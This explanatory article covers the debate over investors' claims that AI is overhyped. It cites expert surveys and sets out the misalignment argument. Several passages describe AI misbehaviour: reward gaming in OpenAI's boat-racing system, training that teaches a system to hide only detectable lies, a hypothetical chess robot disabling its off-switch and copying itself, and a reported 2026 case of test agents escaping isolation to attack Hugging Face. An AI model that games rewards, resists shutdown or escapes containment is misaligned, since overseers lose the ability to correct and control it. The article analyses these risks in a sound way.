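# Investors' arguments that AI is overhyped and fears of killer robots are exaggerated

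## How investors came to argue about killer robots

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a text, driving a car or writing a program. Since about 2015, several prominent venture capitalists, who invest in young technology companies, have argued that the public fears this software too much. Some physicists, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and other investors disagree, and the most worried of them think advanced AI could cause human extinction. The usual shorthand for the subject is "killer robots", but the phrase covers three different things, and an argument that works against one may not work against the others.

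### Three things people call killer robots

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not need to be very intelligent or have any ill will. The example in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do not count, because humans make all their targeting decisions. The "killer robots" in the title of Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (August 2015) are autonomous weapons.

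Malevolent machines are familiar from films. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. Michael Littman, a Brown University computer scientist quoted in Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015), had this picture in mind when he called it unrealistic to predict "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us".

The remaining case is a capable AI system whose goals conflict with human survival. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave an example in a documentary, as Vanian reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017). If a hedge fund told its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio, the most profitable plan might be to bet against consumer stocks, buy defence stocks and start a war. People would die because the instruction left out everything else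 the fund's owners care about, even though the AI hated no one.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Metz recounted a small case in a real system. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and encouraged it to win as many points as it could. The system won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The episode is evidence that a system can follow its instructions without doing what its developers intended, but it doesn't show how much damage misalignment could cause in a stronger system.

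Much of the early debate mixed these cases up. After Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates voiced alarm, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) argued in part that AI "can be smart without being sentient". That is a fair reply to someone who expects *The Terminator*, but it doesn't answer Musk's portfolio example, since a system can pursue a badly chosen goal without being conscious. The article also makes a better objection, that nobody will create superintelligent AI suddenly or by accident. This is relevant to conflicting goals because it concerns how much warning people would get.

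Readers made the same mistake with autonomous weapons. In a thread on the web forum MetaFilter, *It has become death, destroyer of worlds* (2015), one user responded to news of the weapons letter with a passage by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, who mocked fears of superintelligence by noting that the most advanced brain simulation was of a worm's brain. Another user, who worked in AI, agreed that the field was primitive but pointed out that the signatories were probably worried about something else. An armed quadcopter does not need to be smarter than a worm in most respects. The mistake can also favour people who are alarmed about AI, because an army's purchase of autonomous weapons is not evidence about whether a future AI system would escape human control.

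### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The warnings often refer to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at almost all intellectual work, and to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that superintelligence could pose an existential risk. On 2 August that year, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

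On 24 October 2014 Musk took questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", which Kedmey quoted in the headline of *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) and critics have used against him ever since. A demon is malevolent, so the image suggested the evil machines of films. But Musk went on to describe a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, which is a point about engineers' overconfidence. He also called for international regulation at the event.

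Hawking followed in December, saying in an interview for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By full AI he meant something that matches or surpasses people. Today this is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Hawking reasoned that such a system would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

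Gates was milder and more specific about timing. Answering questions on Reddit in January 2015, he said he expected machines to do many jobs for us first, without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". He thought their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern a few decades after that. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* contrasted his answer with the view of Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory and did not think that people would lose control of AI.

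That same month the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies existential risks, published an open letter on AI research. Galef announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) on 11 January. The letter is much milder than the cry of alarm people often remember. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not call for a ban or a pause. Hawking, Musk and Horvitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who both thought the fear of superintelligence misplaced. A signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence that the signer expected a catastrophe.

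The July letter was a separate document with a narrower demand. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, announced it on 28 July 2015 at a research conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and feared an arms race. They argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market, terrorists and warlords. The letter does not mention superintelligence or conscious machines. Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people signed within about a day, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). A later copy from the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

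Within seven months, the same institute had helped to organise two letters, one requesting safety research and the other proposing a weapons ban. Hawking and Musk signed both, and the public understandably came to treat the two as the same issue.

### The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, had tried to persuade Musk in private. On 19 November 2014 he hosted a dinner at his home in Palo Alto, where LeCun and other Facebook staff told Musk that he was wrong. LeCun told Metz that Musk replied, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

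The disagreement became public in July 2017. Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation. During a live broadcast by Zuckerberg, a viewer asked him about Musk's fears, CTV News reported. Zuckerberg said he could not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". He said he worried that panic at such an early stage would hold back self-driving cars and AI in health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

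This was a weak argument because neither man addressed the other's reasons, so readers could only choose whom to trust. The newspaper coverage did not help. Metz reduced Musk's fear to the idea that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us" and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though Musk's own portfolio example can be understood without them.

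The writer Sam Harris feared that an arms race would leave no time to build superintelligence safely. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Harris he had made the problem up, and implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Etzioni added that the AI systems of the day were too limited for the worry to make sense, and that it was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind, told Metz that he found both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme. He thought that the threat had not yet arrived and that the time to prepare was before it did.

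### What venture capitalists do, and why they talk so much

A venture capitalist buys stakes in young companies and profits if a few of them grow very large. Most of the money comes from outside investors called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, while the venture firm chooses the companies. The firm usually charges its limited partners a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and keeps about 20% of any profit.

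In 2023, for example, the actor Ashton Kutcher said that Sound Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, had put together a fund for AI companies in about five weeks. The fund planned to invest $243 million and already held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs that train the most capable AI models, Fortune (2023) reported. According to NDTV Profit's *'Kind Of Cool'*, Sound Ventures put around $435 million into Anthropic over several rounds, and the stake was worth about $7 billion by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. That is about sixteen times what the firm invested, but it won't realize the gain until it sells. If Sound Ventures keeps the customary fifth of the gain, it would earn about $1.3 billion.

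An investor can lose only what they put into a company but can make many times that amount, so missing a great company costs more than backing a bad one. Andreessen and Altman (2025) discussed this rule on a podcast. It is sensible when losses are limited, but people who worry about existential risk are thinking about the opposite kind of bet, in which a single bad outcome outweighs any number of good ones. This difference probably explains some of the misunderstanding between the two groups.

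Investors became public commentators largely because the best founders can choose whose money to take, so a venture firm needs a reputation. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), went further than most to build one. According to Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz*, it rose by courting journalists and later began to publish its own story directly. Its former in-house analyst Benedict Evans liked to call it "a media company that monetizes through VC". Axios' *The new media mogul* (2021) described the firm as wanting more influence over how people think about technology. a16z now also offers founders an in-house media team that helps them win attention and legitimacy.

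An investor with large AI holdings stands to lose if public fear leads to strict regulation. That is a reason to check the investor's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Investors also disagreed with one another. Luke Nosek and Aaron VanDevender of the venture firm Founders Fund signed the January 2015 letter. Musk said he had invested in the AI company Vicarious to keep an eye on the field, not to make a return. Vicarious told Popular Science that it was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence.

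### Language models and AI agents

Hawking gave his BBC interview because he had new speech software. Part of it, from the makers of a smartphone keyboard, learned his habits and suggested the word he might want next. A language model also predicts the next word, but on a far larger scale. Its developers take a vast body of text and have a computer adjust billions of numbers, little by little, until the program predicts each next word well. Further training then steers it towards answers that people find useful or that a computer can check. To answer a question, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way.

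People don't write the resulting rules by hand and can't simply read them off the numbers. Zuckerberg conceded in testimony to Congress in April 2018 that many of his company's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand".

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Most agents today are built around a language model. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model might write a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the contents as text, the model writes its next command, and the loop continues until the repair is finished or something stops it. This matters for safety because an agent can delete a file or pay the wrong account by mistake, while a chatbot only produces text that a person may or may not act on. In 2015, both camps were arguing about general-purpose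 agents that did not yet exist.

### Two meanings of "overhyped"

Someone who calls AI overhyped may mean that it does less, or earns less, than its sellers advertise, or that it is less dangerous than people fear. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Littman's examples illustrate the first combination, AI that disappoints and still does harm. He dismissed the idea of computers waking up, but he took seriously the dangers of trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off large numbers of people. Mediocre software could cause such harm if it controlled something important. An autonomous weapon is more dangerous if it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. If investors have paid too much for an AI company, they have misjudged its future profits, but we can infer very little from that about the damage its products could do.

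Zuckerberg and Horvitz believed, roughly, that AI would be as useful as its promoters claimed but that fears about it were exaggerated. Horvitz expected "incredible benefits from machine intelligence in all realms of life" and no loss of control.

There is one real link between the two claims. A system too weak to make and carry out plans cannot defeat people who want to switch it off, so a weak AI whose goals conflict with theirs is mostly a nuisance. Etzioni made this point in Palm Springs. But the argument holds only while AI stays weak, and it is awkward for an investor who also tells clients that AI will soon transform every industry. It also doesn't apply to autonomous weapons, which can kill even if their AI is weak.

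### The investors' arguments from 2015 to 2026

The investors' case has changed along with the technology. In 2015 Andreessen dismissed the fears because he thought AI was progressing too slowly to justify them. By 2023 millions of people were using language models, and in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* he argued instead that software has no motive to kill anyone. In September 2026 the dispute turned to the people issuing the warnings, including heads of frontier labs, and what they stand to gain.

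## The argument that AI progress is too slow to fear

Marc Andreessen joked about frightening AI at least twice in 2015. On 11 June he wrote on Twitter that people had gone "in one step" from saying it was horrible "how little progress has been made" to saying it was horrible how much had been made. The mathematician John D. Cook quoted the tweet on his blog the same day. The joke is that nobody seems to have been pleased in between, and it suggests that the public mood had changed more than the technology. Cook imagined someone asking Pandora how she was getting on with the box, and Pandora replying that the lid wouldn't budge, until suddenly it did. This is a good answer to the tweet, because progress can be slow for years and then fast, and a person who complained about both could be right both times.

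Andreessen made the other joke at Opticon, the yearly conference of Optimizely, a software company in which a16z had invested. Optimizely's chief executive, Dan Siroker, asked him whether a computer would one day replace everyone in the room. According to Optimizely, whose account mostly paraphrases him, Andreessen said that machines were better at some jobs, such as disarming a bomb, but that tools mainly "magnify our abilities". He said new technologies often scare people at first and later become indispensable, and gave the example of early motor cars, which moved at 15 miles an hour and terrified people so much that drivers had to have someone walk hundreds of yards ahead with a red flag. Andreessen promised to tell the audience when he found a startup building the killer robot. a16z released the conversation on 20 August as a podcast, *Tech's Biggest Ideas and How They Take Hold* (2015).

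The comparison with cars is partly fair, because people do overreact to new machines, and the red flags look silly now. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and they would kill many more without the driving tests, speed limits and seat belts that governments introduced after seeing what went wrong. Cars are also a selective example, since critics of other technologies were right, including the doctors who warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s.

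Societies could adapt to cars because each crash harmed a few people and everyone else could learn from it. Andreessen recommended much the same approach at Opticon, telling the audience to run experiments, make small bets and learn as they went. He was also cautious about predicting speed, saying "It may happen fast, it may happen slow." His advice is sound if people can recover from any single mistake, which those who fear a catastrophe deny.

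### Embarrassed researchers and slow robots

The argument from slow progress is only implicit in the two jokes. One explicit version is that the people who build AI are embarrassed by how little they have achieved, so the rest of us have nothing to fear. This claim has no clear author. Andreessen's tweet is not an example, since he mentioned neither researchers nor embarrassment.

A similar argument appeared in press coverage of a robot contest in June 2015. The Robot Report wrote that "nobody needs to worry about a Terminator creating havoc anytime soon", because the roboticists seemed to have made "limited progress" in a year and a half. At the previous contest, in December 2013, the robots had hung from tethers to keep them from falling over. They took so long to open doors and climb ladders that reporters compared the event to watching paint dry. Many researchers had begun to give up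 on full autonomy and think about teams of people and robots instead.

This is good evidence that nobody was about to build a Terminator, but much weaker evidence about software. A program that trades shares or writes other programs doesn't need to walk, so it could improve quickly even if walking robots improve slowly.

Someone quoted in Alphr's *Reality check* said that the weirder a risk sounds, the more embarrassing it is to study. If so, researchers may have kept quiet about killer robots in 2015 partly because they wanted to look respectable.

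### The scientists' case

Some of the researchers whom journalists quoted against the alarm had serious reasons. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The website Fusion published an article on his views in February 2015, and Siegel (2015) pointed roboticists to it in *The case against killer robots*. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Ng argued that the "future is so uncertain" that nobody can usefully study such distant dangers, and that researchers should work on immediate and better-defined problems.

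In a September 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks argued that bad predictions about AI made people afraid of things that were not going to happen. He criticized a news graphic which predicted that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He said that no robots were doing that work yet and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing it. He also thought that AGI research was stuck on problems about fifty years old. He approved of a New York Times article that Oren Etzioni had just published, which argued against treating AI as an existential threat but proposed some rules for it.

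The history of AI supports these investors' argument. Researchers launched the field at a conference in 1956, and people have been predicting ever since that real AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, the technology disappointed funders and they cut back their support. Such periods are called AI winters. Fortune (2021) explained that what works in a laboratory often fails in the real world. The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by following large numbers of hand-written rules. They made impressive demonstrations, but they cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases that the rules didn't cover. A reader of Cook's blog recalled placing hopes in turn on a giant store of human knowledge, neural networks, swarms of simple programs and quantum computers, and being disappointed by each.

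The AI systems of 2015 also did one task each. A program that labelled photographs could not plan a journey, and its developers had to retrain it on different examples to make it do anything else. An impressive result from a machine doesn't show that it can do other things, but we tend to forget this because a person who is brilliant at one thing can usually do many ordinary things as well.

Self-driving cars were the standard example of the gap between demonstrations and products. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, noted how slowly the demonstrations were turning into something people could buy, although he took the worries about AI seriously. Brooks pointed out that Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, let only 400 pre-approved people use its trial service in Phoenix. He was enthusiastic about driverless cars in the long term but expected them "to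 take longer than most people think".

At its strongest, then, the argument has three premises:

1. The people who build AI report little progress towards general intelligence.
2. AI would need general intelligence to be dangerous.
3. If progress speeds up, people will notice and have time to react.

If AI progress is as slow as these investors argue, worrying now wastes effort and may do harm by delaying useful products.

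### Slow progress as a forecast

People who build AI systems know best what those systems can do today, but they are much worse at predicting what someone else's method will do in ten years, and the game of Go shows why.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so a computer cannot play well by trying every sequence of moves. In 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of several stones against professionals, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player on equal terms. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

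DeepMind had trained a neural network on millions of positions from games between strong human players until it could suggest plausible moves, then improved it by having it play versions of itself. It trained another network to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead mainly along the moves these networks rated as promising. Researchers' disappointment with progress in their field mostly reflects the methods they have already tried. Coulom had been honest about the state of his field but was still wrong by about eight years, largely because the decisive improvement came from neural networks, which had been getting better at other tasks, such as recognising images.

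AlphaGo could only play Go, so Ng and Brooks could fairly have called it another single-task system. Language was a harder test, and in 2017 Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, told a panel that it was too complex for chatbots to master with techniques like deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Fortune (2017) reported his view that these bots performed parlour tricks and "can’t say anything true about the real world". He was right about the chatbots of 2017, but five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on deep learning. People still argue about how well such models understand what they write, but the models do more than make loosely relevant remarks.

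Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who later helped announce the weapons letter, liked to cite an older example. The physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently said that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The failed predictions since 1956 support the other side equally well, and self-driving cars show that builders can be too optimistic. Together, these examples suggest that the range of plausible dates is wide and that slow progress so far does not rule out the early ones. For example, another AI winter looked possible in the late 2010s, but Michael Littman, the computer scientist who had dismissed the idea of machines waking up, told Fortune in 2021 that the field had "dodged" it.

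### What AI researchers believed

The argument also depends on what people building AI report, and in 2015 journalists mostly asked the same few. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post that year on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that articles in Popular Science, Fusion and elsewhere quoted only Ng, Yann LeCun and a couple of others. He responded with his own list of researchers who had made several strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. Each was either a professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry.

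Alexander named ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good from the early days of computing. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on learning by trial and error, expected that future AIs "will not be under our control". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

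The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried. It cannot show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose people who held the views he wanted to document. The people on the list also did not all want the same outcome. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, thought machines would overtake us and welcomed them as our heirs.

Surveys are a better check. Alexander cited one published in 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which researchers on average estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. He warned that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to reply.

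The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four rounds, and the questions have changed little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. Each time, her team asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

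| Survey taken | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The team published the last of these only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on it, says that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from 2,052 people, and then removed some of them because it had invited them by mistake.

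In 2016, sceptics such as Ng and Brooks described their colleagues' expectations fairly well. Researchers' combined forecast gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. But even though they expected it to take decades, they also gave a median 5% chance that its long-run effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

By the end of 2024 the forecast had shrunk from 45 years to 18. The biggest drop, about a dozen years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the release changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. A group whose forecast can move that far in one year did not know much about the next forty. This weakens arguments that relied on the old date, but it should also make us cautious about the new one.

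The extinction figures come from a question that covers permanent loss of power as well as death, so none of them is a probability of extinction alone. In 2023 the median answer was 5%, but some people gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers ranging from 0% to 100%. The median then doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In December 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

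Critics of the surveys are right that the answers depend heavily on wording. When the team asked in December 2024 about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the halfway date moved from 2042 to 2098. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would remain out of their reach for another 56 years. The team is not sure what explains the gap. Many respondents had probably never thought the matter through and were reacting to the wording. How to combine thousands of answers into one date is also open to debate, and AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on that problem.

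Nine in ten people invited to the latest survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the risk figures are too high. Such an effect can be strong. In a survey taken before a public event on AI at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference between the two surveys to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

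Grace's team looked for such bias in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team could not compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics had underestimated the method, partly because her write-up of the 2022 survey had been so short.

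The surveys also probably include too few people from frontier labs, which now publish less at the conferences the surveys draw on. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former lab employees in 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

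Knowing how to build AI is a different skill from judging how it will affect the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had encountered few of the central ideas of safety research, which weakens their reassurances and their alarm about equally. Still, the surveys are good enough to refute the claim that the people who build AI see nothing to worry about. About half of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and non-respondents would have to be very different for that view to be rare.

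### Danger without general intelligence

Some of the worried researchers agreed that AI would need general intelligence to be dangerous. Legg said the risks of advanced AI would become "practically important" only after AI had passed human level. This is plausible for a system that would have to defeat people trying to switch it off.

Most other harms, such as those from autonomous weapons, do not depend on general intelligence, so for them the premise is false. Researchers worry most about dangers of this kind. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 83% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% felt that way about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study, more than 4,000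 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, but sceptics can fairly say that extinction is not what most researchers think about first.

Treating general intelligence as a single threshold is also a problem because abilities improve unevenly. A system may be very bad at mowing a lawn but very good at finding weaknesses in other people's software, so Brooks's count of gardening robots could stay at zero while other dangers grew. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which had a security problem whether or not the agents counted as generally intelligent.

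### Time to react

In his remark about Mars, Ng assumes that there will be time. A reply reproduced in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* points out that the comparison also takes for granted that the danger is easy to manage and that we are unlikely even to try to move billions of people to Mars. But people were trying to build general intelligence in 2015. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Legg and his co-founders took the risks seriously enough to make an AI ethics board one of their conditions.

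Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is not a reason to wait either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used to say that it would take between five and five hundred years. David McAllester, another researcher on Alexander's list, drew the opposite conclusion from Ng and argued that it is prudent to start thinking about safety early because nobody can predict the date. Even the relatively cautious survey of 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That chance is high if the safety work that must come first might take decades.

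The sceptics' best reply is that AI will improve gradually, so its early failures will be small and engineers can fix them, as they did with cars. McAllester himself expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and to provide a good test bed. The alternative is the runaway self-improvement that Good described in the 1960s and Hawking later feared. It is much harder to judge whether that could happen, and whether early failures would reveal the dangerous ones, than to observe that robots climbed ladders slowly in 2015.

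The two sides of the 2015 debate wanted similar things. Alexander found that sceptics repeatedly made two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. They thought a few good people should start on the preliminary work. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) reported a similar view from a group of experts that summer, that the fears might be overblown but researchers needed to start thinking about security measures. Musk, who had likened developing AI to summoning a demon, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research, as Fortune (2015) reported.

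Researchers' agreement on the need for AI safety research has lasted better than their agreement on how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 72% of the researchers surveyed wanted more work on AI safety. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but both show little sign that researchers are embarrassed by slow progress.

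## The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two main ways AI could lead to human extinction. People could cause it with the help of AI, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The second, known as misalignment, gets more attention. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out its central idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). One of the most careful versions of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each.

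Public warnings usually state the conclusion without the argument. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Horvitz, who in 2015 had not expected people to lose control of AI, signed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days later he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't expect AI to wipe out humanity. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

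Some warnings are now more urgent. The Irish Times reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said a swarm of AI systems could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. A researcher at the company put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. Amodei's claim is about what AI systems could do. To argue that this would lead to a catastrophe, one also needs reasons to think that the systems would do it and that nobody would stop them.

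### Goals are hard to specify

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. Russell uses the myth to explain the trouble with giving a machine a fixed objective. People leave out of their instructions whatever they take for granted, and a machine that pursues only the stated objective will sacrifice those things whenever doing so helps. A more capable machine makes this worse because it can find more extreme solutions. In a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Russell attributed the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objective.

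Another problem is that developers train a language model by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Carlsmith points out that if a developer penalises a system whenever somebody catches it lying, the system may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Developers could see on the screen that OpenAI's boat-racing system had crashed its way to a high score, but they would find it much harder to spot a system that had learned to avoid only detectable lies, because it would pass the test.

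A really intelligent system would probably know what its designers meant, but knowing what people want does not by itself make a system pursue it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. In principle, even a superintelligence might aim only to count grains of sand. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that plays suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. If its developers make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing rather than starting to play to win.

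The thesis is about what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. Carlsmith concedes that intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice, particularly if developers work hard at it. The argument only requires that decent goals don't follow automatically from intelligence.

### Different goals, the same intermediate aims

In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess robot. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

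Suppose a chess-playing robot plays ten games an hour and chooses whichever plan it expects to produce the most games. Its owner intends to switch it off in an hour. It will play ten more games if it lets him, or a hundred if it disables the switch and plays through the night. It therefore disables the switch, because it needs power to play chess, even though it has no fear of death and nobody told it to survive. Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, although adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

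Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental aim is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as people earn money to spend it. Some of these aims help with so many final goals that very different agents would share them. Two examples are staying in operation and keeping one's present goals. A system that collects books has a reason to stop anybody from changing its goal to burning them, because it would then collect fewer. Extra computing power, money and energy are useful for almost any goal, as is becoming more capable. If Bostrom is right, people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

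Bostrom claimed only that the thesis holds for a wide range of goals and situations, not all of them. A system that only has to answer its current question gains little by surviving until tomorrow, and a program that can copy itself needn't protect any particular machine. An agent might change its own goals if that persuaded others to trust it. The chess robot also gains nothing by fighting its owner if he is certain to win.

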